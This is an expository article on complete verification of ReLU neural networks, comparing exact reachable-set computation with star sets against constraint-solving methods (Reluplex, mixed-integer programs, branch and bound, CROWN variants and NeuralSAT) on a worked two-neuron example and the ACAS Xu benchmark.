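# Exact Reachable Sets or Constraint Solving: Two Routes to Complete Neural Network Verification

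## The question a complete verifier answers

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software and hardware) that checks what a trained neural network can output. It covers every input in a chosen set, usually an infinite one, whereas testing covers only a sample. Verification either proves that no input in the set produces a forbidden output or finds one that does. Much of the interest in it comes from people who want to use networks in aircraft and cars, where a bad input that testing missed could kill people. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time and memory, always correctly determines whether any input in the set produces a forbidden output. Some complete verifiers compute the exact set of outputs the network can produce and check it for forbidden ones, while others search for a single input that produces one.

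### Networks, input sets and unsafe sets

A feed-forward network sends a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and then applies a simple function, the activation function, to each entry separately. The networks that matter here use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero. Layer i computes

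yᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0),

and y₀ is the input. Each entry of yᵢ is the output of one neuron. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. Training chooses the weights and biases, and by the time verification starts they are constants.

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, write I for the set of inputs under consideration and U for the unsafe set, the outputs that the property forbids. Linear inequalities describe both. The output range, Range(NN, I), is the set of all outputs that the network NN produces from inputs in I, and the verification problem is to decide whether

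Range(NN, I) ∩ U = ∅.

If the intersection is empty, the network is safe with respect to this property. Otherwise, at least one input in I produces an output in U, and any such input is a counterexample.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) frames the same question in terms of permitted outputs. Every input in the input set must produce a permitted output, and the unsafe set is everything outside the permitted set. This choice affects the geometry a little. Suppose an image classifier assigns each image to the class with the highest score, and changing each pixel by up to ε should not alter the class. The input set is a small box around the image. The permitted outputs are those where the right class scores higher than every rival, which is a single block of inequalities. The forbidden outputs are those where at least one rival ties or wins,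 which is a union of pieces that a verifier can handle by checking each rival separately.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier may return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call it sound if the property really holds whenever it returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and the property really is violated whenever it returns "violated". They list termination, which means stopping after finitely many steps, as a separate requirement. A verifier that meets all three requirements always returns the correct answer eventually.

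Incomplete verifiers exist because approximation takes less computation. Such a tool might compute a set that contains the whole output range plus some outputs the network never produces. If this larger set doesn't intersect U, the property holds. If they do intersect, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs the network never produces. Completeness is of little use without soundness, since a program that returned "holds" for every property would be complete.

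The two possible answers also need different evidence. Soltanalian (2026) notes in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that an unsafe verdict needs one witness, while a safe verdict needs a statement about every point of the input set. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A wrong safe verdict is much harder to catch, and verifiers have bugs like other software, so people now build test problems to expose such errors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe two sets of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SoundnessBench contains properties with planted counterexamples that the usual attack methods tend to miss. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logical formulas rewritten as networks, half of them satisfiable and half not, so the right verdict is known in advance.

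### Regions, paths and unstable neurons

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive, in which case it outputs the input unchanged, and off when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero. If the mode of every neuron in the network is fixed, each layer reduces to multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, with zeros in the rows of the neurons that are off. The layers then combine into one formula, Ax + c, so the network is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant.

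Each neuron's mode can be written as a linear inequality. With the modes of all earlier layers fixed, the number that enters a neuron is an affine function of the network's input x, and "on" means that this function is at least zero. The inputs that share one combination of modes therefore form a polytope (a shape bounded by flat faces), cut out of the input set by one inequality per neuron. This polytope is a region, and its combination of modes is a path. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe the regions as cells of a polyhedral complex, meaning that they fit together like tiles and meet only along shared faces.

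A network with N neurons has 2^N combinations of modes, so it has at most 2^N paths, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. This bound is usually far too high, and a small network in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows why. It has one input x, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them, so it returns the absolute value of x. Over the interval from −1 to 1, both neurons can switch, which gives four possible combinations. Only two of them describe more than a single point, because x and −x are never both positive or both negative. Over the interval from 0 to 1, neither neuron switches, because the first never receives a negative number and the second never receives a positive one, so a single region covers the whole interval.

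A neuron is unstable if its input can take both signs over the input set. Only unstable neurons can multiply the number of paths, and whether a neuron is unstable depends on the input set as much as on the weights. The number of regions a real network has over a realistic input set has to be found empirically, and it varies enormously with the number of inputs that may change.

The problem that remains inside one region is a linear program. Solving it means finding values for a list of real variables that satisfy given linear equations and inequalities and, if there is an objective, maximise or minimise a linear expression. Known algorithms do this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

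For verification, the variables are the coordinates of x. The constraints are the inequalities that define the input set, the region, and the unsafe set, with the last applied to Ax + c. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no region has one, the network is safe. In principle, a complete verifier could work just by solving this problem for each region in turn.

### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

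Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true/false terms, and the task is to make at least one term true in every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when the clause has a true term and 0 when it has none. The network adds these values over all clauses, and an input that makes the total equal the number of clauses is a solution of the formula. Because network inputs are real numbers, the translation also has to force them close to 0 or 1.

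Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the forcing step did not quite work and that the other half of the proof also had a gap. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the certificate without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves. Their certificate is the list of on/off choices, which leaves only a linear program to solve. I find this proof more informative because it shows that the difficulty comes entirely from the on/off choices, and that the problem is polynomial for any fixed number of ReLUs.

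Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the opposite question, whether the network is safe, is coNP-hard (at least as hard as the complement of any problem in NP) for the same kind of network.

Unless P equals NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every instance. Soltanalian's technical report argues that the hard instances do not depend on finely tuned weights. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 to every weight and bias of a network built from a 3-SAT formula almost never changes the correct verdict, because the margin between safe and unsafe grows at the same rate as the total effect of the noise. Under a standard complexity assumption, it follows that no exact verifier is fast for every starting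 network, even when its running time is averaged over the noise.

These worst-case results don't describe typical trained networks, as Soltanalian also points out. They don't identify which instances are hard, and they don't mean that a verifier must visit 2^N cases. Froese and colleagues show that enumerating the regions takes polynomial time when the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, although the exponent grows with both. They also show that, under another common assumption, no method does essentially better in the worst case. In practice, the only way to find out how a verifier performs is to run it on benchmarks.

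### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Nearly everyone has used the same benchmark, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turn advisories. It was originally a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was uncomfortably large for certified avionics, so its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table in under 3 MB. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues note that these cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the simulated points.

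Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, which are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

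Katz and colleagues defined ten properties. The first four, which most comparisons use, concern the score for "clear of conflict":

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is at least about 55,948 feet away and much slower than the own aircraft | The score stays at or below 1,500 |
| 2 | As for property 1 | The score is never the highest, so "clear of conflict" is never the worst option |
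| 3 | The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, directly ahead and approaching | The score is not the lowest, so the network does not advise "clear of conflict" |
| 4 | The intruder is at the same distance ahead, moving away but more slowly than the own aircraft | As for property 3 |

Property 4 fixes the relative heading at zero, so only four of the five inputs vary. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to one network and check for consistent advice in a particular situation. For example, one checks that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

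A network can be "unsafe" in the technical sense used here and still be acceptable. Katz and colleagues found that property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but they judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Even a proof of all ten properties would not show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, because that would require a model of how they fly.

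The original study checked some properties on only a subset of the networks. Later evaluations cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which gives 180 instances. The 2026 competition adds the six single-network properties, for a total of 186, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances did not finish. The search still stayed far from the worst case. The deepest nesting of on/off guesses, averaged over the networks tested for each property, was between 21 and 69, in networks with 300 ReLUs.

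### Real numbers and floating point

The definitions above treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. Exact arithmetic avoids this rounding, but Katz and colleagues say it is at least ten times slower, and their solver used double precision. It measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded 10^−6. They say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

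Rounding also makes it less clear what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition accepted inputs that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another earned credit for a counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues report that under the 2026 rules, the organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program for executing networks, and a full counterexample must satisfy every constraint exactly. If only the output constraints fail, and by no more than 10^−4, the tool keeps its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. The reference program also rounds, so the result for cases very close to the boundary still depends on convention.

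*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about the real-number model need not hold for the deployed network, because hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and get a different sum. Using exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not remove this discrepancy.

### Two routes to an answer

Complete verifiers for ReLU networks work in two ways, both of which start from the real-number model. Set propagation pushes the entire input set through the network layer by layer, splitting it in two wherever a neuron is unstable. This produces one output set per path, and together these sets make up the exact output range. The verifier then checks each of them against the unsafe set. The method needs a set representation that makes these operations efficient, such as star sets, which are affine images of polytopes.

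Constraint solving starts from the unsafe set U and doesn't need to describe the outputs outside it. It combines the input constraints, the network's equations and the inequalities that define U into one system, then searches for a solution. The search may use an SMT solver (a program that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic), a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers), or branch and bound, which estimates the output over a subproblem and splits the subproblem when the estimate is too loose. Any solution is a counterexample, so "satisfiable" in a solver's output means the network is unsafe, and "unsatisfiable" means it is safe.

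## How each route decides the same small network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to solve by hand with every method. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and it computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂),

y = h₁ + h₂.

The unsafe set contains every output with y ≥ 2.5.

This network is small enough to check with simple algebra. The lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the input square, and they cut it into four triangles, one for each path. The output y is 2x₁ when both neurons are on, x₁ + x₂ when only the first is on, x₁ − x₂ when only the second is on, and 0 when both are off. None of these expressions exceeds 2 anywhere in the square, so the network is safe. The methods below reach the same conclusion by steps that also work on networks with hundreds of neurons, which have too many cases to list by hand.

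### Set propagation with star sets

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, carried out set propagation with star sets. A star set has three parts: a centre c, a generator matrix G and a polytope P. It represents all points

x = c + Gα, with α in P.

For the input square, c is the zero vector, G is the identity matrix, and P is the square, so α equals the input.

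A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns c + Gα into (Wc + b) + (WG)α before the ReLUs act, so the new star set is (Wc + b, WG, P). The polytope P stays the same, and the step requires two matrix products.

Cutting the set works by substitution. A half-space is the set of points with dx ≤ e, where d is a row vector and e is a number. Putting c + Gα in place of x gives

(dG)α ≤ e − dc,

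which is one more linear inequality on α. The verifier adds it to the list that defines P and leaves c and G alone. Both operations are exact.

After the first layer of the example, G has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the star set contains all possible pairs (z₁, z₂), which form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). To find which signs z₁ can take, the verifier minimises and maximises α₁ + α₂ over P. The results are −2 and 2, so the neuron is unstable and the verifier must split the set. One copy receives the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and needs no other change. The other copy receives α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, and the verifier applies the ReLU by setting the first row of its G to zero. The right half of the diamond stays where it is, and the left half collapses onto the vertical segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2).

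In both copies z₂ can still take either sign, so each of them splits again. The output layer then adds the two coordinates, which turns each of the four pieces into an interval:

| Path | Constraints added to the square | Output | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | 2α₁ | 0 to 2 |
| Only the first on | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | α₁ + α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Only the second on | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ − α₂ | 0 to 2 |
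| Both off | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 only |

The union of the four pieces is the interval from 0 to 2, the exact output range. To compare a piece with the unsafe set, the verifier adds y ≥ 2.5 as another half-space and checks whether any α satisfies all the constraints. With both neurons on, for instance, α would have to satisfy 2α₁ ≥ 2.5 and α₁ ≤ 1. None of the four sets of constraints has a solution, so the network is safe.

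Only two steps use linear programs: finding the range of a neuron and checking a finished piece against the unsafe set. The example needs ten programs: two for z₁, two for z₂ in each of the two copies, and one final check for each of the four paths. Tran and colleagues show that each final check has as many variables as α has entries, and that its constraints are those of the input set and the unsafe set plus at most one per ReLU. In the example, that is two variables and seven constraints. For ACAS Xu, α has five entries however wide the layers are. The programs therefore stay small, and the running time depends mainly on how many there are.

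A verifier can also skip some of these linear programs. *NNV* (Tran, Yang et al., 2020) describes a tool that first estimates a neuron's range from the ranges of the separate entries of α. If a neuron computed x₁ + x₂ + 3, this estimate would put its input between 1 and 5, and the tool could treat the neuron as on without solving a linear program. For z₁ and z₂, the estimate runs from −2 to 2, so the tool still has to solve the linear programs.

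Earlier exact methods stored each set as a plain polytope, a list of half-spaces in the current coordinates. This makes cutting trivial, but the affine step is slow when the map sends many points to the same place, as it does when a ReLU sets a coordinate to zero. The old inequalities then involve a coordinate that no longer varies, and the verifier has to work out new ones. It usually does this by converting the half-spaces into corner points, mapping the corners, and converting back. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2^n corners, so the conversion can be enormous. Bak and colleagues note that nobody knows an efficient general method for high dimensions. Star sets avoid the problem because P stays in the coordinates of the input. NNV offers both representations, and its polytope version timed out on most of the ACAS Xu networks.

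Tools based on star sets now usually try faster methods before they compute the exact pieces. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition, NNV first runs sample inputs in search of a counterexample. It then computes sets that are slightly too large, with increasing precision, and generally leaves the exact computation for last.

### Reluplex: repairing a trial solution

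Constraint solving starts by adding y ≥ 2.5 to the list of constraints. Every constraint is linear except the two ReLU links, between z₁ and h₁ and between z₂ and h₂. A general-purpose SMT solver would write each link as an either/or and work through the combinations. Katz and colleagues found this practical only for very small networks. Their solver, Reluplex, delays the either/or choices for as long as it can.

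Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable, and some values may break their bounds during the search. An equation expresses each "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones, and only the non-basic variables can change directly. Simplex corrects an out-of-bounds basic variable by pivoting. It solves the variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables, which swaps their roles, and then sets the out-of-bounds variable to a value within its bounds. If no non-basic variable can move an out-of-bounds variable toward its bounds without breaking its own, the constraints contradict each other.

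In Reluplex, each neuron has two variables, one for the number entering the ReLU and one for the number leaving it, like z₁ and h₁ here. At first they may disagree. Reluplex corrects broken bounds first and then broken links, and it may repair a link by changing either of its two variables. One possible run on the example starts like this:

| Step | x₁, x₂ | z₁, z₂ | h₁, h₂ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
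| Start with zeros | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | y should be at least 2.5 |
| Raise y to 2.5 by raising h₁ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.5, 0 | h₁ should be 0 |
| Raise z₁ to 2.5, then bring the inputs back into bounds | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2.5, 0 | h₁ should be 2 |
| Lower h₁ to 2, which raises h₂ because y stays at 2.5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0.5 | h₂ should be 0 |
| Raise z₂ to 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | h₁ should be 1.5 |

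These repairs can never succeed, because h₁ + h₂ has to be 2.5 while both neurons are on, but z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁ and cannot exceed 2. Fixing one link therefore always breaks the other. Reluplex counts the repairs to each link and splits when the count reaches 5, a limit that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. In the branch where z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero, so h₂ would have to be 2.5, which is impossible because z₂ is at most 2. In the other branch, h₁ equals z₁, and only the link between z₂ and h₂ remains.

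Reluplex can avoid even this split by tightening bounds as it goes. Since z₁ and z₂ are at most 2, so are h₁ and h₂. Because h₁ = y − h₂ and y ≥ 2.5, h₁ is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output must be on, so h₁ = z₁, and the same argument gives h₂ = z₂. All the constraints are now linear, and they give y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so Reluplex returns "unsatisfiable".

The same effect occurs in real networks such as ACAS Xu, where Katz and colleagues found that bound tightening often settled the remaining ReLUs once the solver had split on about 10% of the total. Contradictory bounds can also show that an earlier split caused the conflict. If a conflict appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the fifth, Reluplex undoes the last three together.

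When a counterexample does exist, repairs alone may find it. Katz and colleagues show this on their small absolute-value network, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a required output of at least 0.5. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5, and successive repairs carry this value back to the input. The resulting assignment satisfies both links, again without a split.

### The mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program expresses the on/off choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Let M be a number that z can never exceed in size. The link h = ReLU(z) then becomes

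h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Mδ, h ≤ z + M(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

This is the big-M encoding. Both neurons in the example can use M = 2. If δ = 0, the third inequality forces h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which with h ≥ z gives h = z, so the neuron is on. The full program contains these constraints for both neurons, the equations for z₁, z₂ and y, the bounds on the inputs, and y ≥ 2.5.

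A solver begins by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The effect on h is easy to calculate. Adding the two upper limits, h ≤ 2δ and h ≤ z + 2 − 2δ, cancels δ and leaves 2h ≤ z + 2, or

h ≤ (z + 2)/2.

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle in the plane of z and h, with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The ReLU follows two sides of the triangle, while the relaxation allows every point in it. At z = 0, for example, the ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any h from 0 to 1.

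The choice of M strongly affects the first bound on y. M = 10 would be just as correct as M = 2 once δ is 0 or 1, but the relaxed limit would be (z + 10)/2 and the first bound on y would be 11 instead of 3. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a separate lower bound l and upper bound u for each neuron. Interval arithmetic can compute these bounds with little computation by passing the lowest and highest possible values through the network one layer at a time. With these bounds, the slanted side of the triangle is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

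If the relaxed program has no solution, neither does the original, and the property holds. Otherwise the solver picks a δ with a fractional value, tries 0 and 1 separately, and relaxes the rest again. General-purpose solvers for such programs are highly developed, but they don't use the fact that the equations come from a network. Bunel and colleagues investigated how much a purpose-built solver could gain.

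### Branch and bound

Constraint solving can treat verification as optimisation. For the example, a verifier must determine whether the maximum of y over the input square is below 2.5. It keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole square. It repeatedly takes one off the list and computes an upper bound on y from a relaxation. If the bound is below 2.5, the subproblem can't contain a counterexample and the verifier discards it. Otherwise, the verifier may run the network on a few inputs from the subproblem, and it stops if one of them is unsafe. If it finds no unsafe input, it splits the subproblem and adds the parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the network is safe.

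With the triangle relaxation for both neurons, the first bound is

y ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This is above 2.5, so it doesn't show whether the property holds. For instance, the relaxation reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), but the network outputs only 2 there, so this input isn't a counterexample.

The verifier now splits on the sign of z₁. In the branch where z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero, and y ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2. This branch closes even though z₂ can still take either sign. In the branch where z₁ ≥ 0, h₁ equals z₁, and the bound is

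y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

The relaxation reaches its maximum of 3 at the input (1, 1), where z₂ = 0. The true h₂ is 0 there, but the relaxation allows 1, which accounts for the whole gap from the correct output of 2. Splitting on z₂ removes this error. If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, and if z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The three closed branches, or leaves, prove that the network is safe.

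The example is symmetric, so splitting on z₂ first would work equally well. In larger networks, the order can change the size of the search considerably. Bunel and colleagues quickly estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound and choose the neuron with the highest score. A later method, Filtered Smart Branching, takes the top few candidates from this ranking and calculates their bounds with bound propagation before choosing one.

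A verifier can also split the input box instead of splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges for z₁ and z₂, which shrink the triangles. Cutting the example at x₁ = 0 gives bounds of 4/3 on the left half and 8/3 on the right. Outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe, so the right half needs another cut. A rule that always halves the longest side would now cut x₂, but both quarters would have a bound of exactly 2.5 and need a further cut, for five leaves in total. Cutting x₁ again at 0.5 instead gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which finishes the proof with three leaves. Bunel and colleagues automate this choice by estimating the bound for a cut along each input and choosing the best. The number of estimates grows with the number of inputs, which is one reason they prefer ReLU splitting for images.

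They also show that Reluplex fits the same scheme, with a looser relaxation. Planet, another early SMT-based verifier, uses the triangle, but Reluplex only requires an unstable neuron's h to be at least 0, at least z and at most u, so its first bound on y would be 2 + 2 = 4. Reluplex still solves the example without splitting because it treats y ≥ 2.5 as a constraint and works backwards from it to the neurons, whereas the plain loop uses the threshold only to decide whether a bound is good enough.

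### Bound propagation on a GPU

Solving a linear program for every subproblem takes time, and linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that make training networks fast. CROWN, a bound propagation method, replaces the linear program with substitutions that work back from the output to the input. In the example, y = h₁ + h₂. Replacing each h by the slanted side of its triangle gives y ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2, and replacing z₁ and z₂ by their formulas gives y ≤ x₁ + 2. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients show which one. Here x₁ is at most 1, so the bound is 3. In a deep network, the same procedure works back through all the layers using mostly matrix multiplications, which run well on GPUs.

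CROWN's bound equals the linear programming bound in this example, but in general it can be weaker. The triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, whereas CROWN uses a single line below the ReLU, h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1 (this α is unrelated to the coordinates of a star set). The lower line matters when a neuron reduces the quantity being maximised. Both neurons in the example add to y, so the slopes have no effect. Later versions of CROWN adjust each slope by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that tightens the bound.

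ReLU splitting causes a more serious problem. In the branch where z₁ ≥ 0, CROWN can replace h₁ by z₁, but it still maximises over the whole input square, including the half where z₁ is negative. This does no harm in the example, where all three leaves still give 2, but it can matter in other networks. Suppose that verifying a larger network requires an upper bound on 2x₂ − x₁ in the branch where z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The maximum over the whole square is 3, at the input (−1, 1), which is outside the branch.

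Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by attaching a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this branch, adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the expression can only raise its value there, so the maximum of the sum is still a valid upper bound. With β = 2 the sum is

2x₂ − x₁ + 2(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ ≤ 1.

This is the true maximum for the branch, reached at (1, 1), and finding it took no linear program.

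Every non-negative β gives a correct bound, so the verifier can take a few gradient steps and stop at any point. At the best β, the bound equals that of a linear program with the split constraints included. It can be tighter still, because the method may also improve the bounds on hidden neurons, which typical linear programming verifiers calculate only once. The multipliers also help detect branches that contain no inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that without them, bound propagation misses many such branches, and the verifier loses completeness unless it runs slow extra checks.

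On a widely used set of image classification problems, the method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. It became the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN, whose name refers to the slopes (α) and the multipliers (β). Linear and mixed-integer programming remain in use. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN adds inequalities, called cutting planes, to tighten the relaxation, and Ladner and colleagues report that it also uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN.

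### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

When plain branch and bound closes a branch, it does not record which signs made the branch impossible. If the same signs occur together in another part of the tree, it must recalculate the bounds. SAT solvers, which search for true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, avoid this repetition by recording each failure as a new clause. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brought the technique to network verification with a tool called NeuralSAT.

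DPLL(T) is the standard design of modern SMT solvers. One part handles the logic and works only with true/false variables, which here represent whether each neuron is on or off. The other part, the theory solver, checks whether the current assignment is consistent with the arithmetic. NeuralSAT's theory solver combines linear programming with the kind of bound propagation that α,β-CROWN uses. If the bounds show that another neuron's sign is now fixed, the theory solver passes this to the logical part.

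In the example with the bounds above, the solver begins with no choices and a bound of 3, which leaves the question open. Suppose it then sets neuron 1 to off. The bound falls to 2, so this choice can't lead to a counterexample, and the solver records the clause "neuron 1 is on". It takes back the choice, and the clause immediately sets neuron 1 to on. The bound is 3 again, so the solver tries neuron 2 off, gets a bound of 2, and records "neuron 2 is on". With both neurons on, the bound is 2. No choice remains to take back, so the answer is "unsatisfiable". The solver reached three conflicts, one for each leaf of the branch-and-bound tree.

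The clauses saved no work here because each one only reversed the choice just made. Theory propagation can help even in a network this small, as Duong and colleagues show with their own two-neuron example. Its hidden neurons receive −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. Once the second neuron is on, the first one's input is at least 0.5, so the theory solver sets the first neuron to on and the search doesn't have to try it off.

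Clauses become useful when they rule out a combination that the search would meet again. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a solver that already has four clauses:

- neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is on;
- neuron 1 is off, neuron 3 is on or neuron 5 is on;
- neuron 2 is off or neuron 4 is on;
- neuron 3 is off or neuron 4 is off.

The solver has set neuron 5 to off as its third decision and neuron 1 to on as its sixth. The first clause now requires neuron 2 to be on, the third requires neuron 4 to be on, and the second requires neuron 3 to be on, which violates the fourth clause. To find the cause, the solver starts with the violated clause and traces each forced value back to the clause that forced it. At each step, it combines that clause with the current one and removes the neuron on which they disagree. Neurons 3, 4 and 2 drop out in turn, which leaves a new clause: neuron 1 is off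 or neuron 5 is on.

Decisions four and five played no part in the conflict, so the solver goes back to decision three. Neuron 5 is still off there, so the new clause forces neuron 1 off. The clause follows from the network and the property, so it holds throughout the search. Whenever neuron 5 is off, the solver can rule out every branch with neuron 1 on, without computing any bounds. A short clause excludes much more of the search than a long one, since a clause that lists thirty decisions excludes only that exact combination.

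Clauses also make restarts worthwhile. An unlucky early choice of neurons can trap a search in a large, unproductive part of the tree. NeuralSAT restarts after a set limit, for example 300 subproblems or 50 seconds. It discards its decisions, keeps the clauses, and tries the neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little for ordinary branch and bound, which would carry nothing over between attempts. In their tests, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of solved problems by 53% on one difficult benchmark.

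Reluplex and Planet also analyse conflicts, as Bunel and colleagues note, and Reluplex can undo several splits at once. But Duong and colleagues think both tools lost much of the benefit by moving the on/off choices from the logical part to the theory solver. NeuralSAT gives every ReLU its own true/false variable from the start, so each conflict can become a clause about particular neurons.

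## Whether the two routes search the same tree

On the two-neuron network, set propagation ended with four pieces and ReLU splitting with three leaves. Both split on the sign of z₁ and then on the sign of z₂. They differed only in the half where z₁ ≤ 0: branch and bound dropped it because its bound was 2, while set propagation split it again. Some constraint solvers explore part of the same tree as set propagation, but others build a different tree, and the smaller tree can take longer to search.

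### Branch and bound as a common description

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues argued that verifiers from several research communities were special cases of branch and bound. They described each verifier by how it picks the next subproblem, how it splits that subproblem, and how it bounds the output on it. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues applied the scheme to more tools, including ReluVal and its successor Neurify, which use gradients to decide where to split. The first four rows below follow their account, and the last applies the same scheme to exact set propagation.

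| Verifier | What it splits | How it picks the split | How it bounds a subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Neuron signs | A neuron whose link it has repaired too often | Linear constraints with a loose relaxation |
| Planet | Neuron signs | No ranking | Linear program with the triangle |
| ReluVal | Input box | The input with the most influence on the output | Intervals whose ends are linear formulas in the inputs |
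| Neurify | Neuron signs | The neuron with the highest gradient score | Linear program |
| Exact set propagation | Neuron signs | The next unstable neuron in layer order | No bound before the last layer, then the exact output set |

Breaking verifiers into parts let researchers combine the parts in new ways. Bunel and colleagues paired Planet's relaxation with input splitting, for example, and some of their combinations ran almost a hundred times faster than earlier tools.

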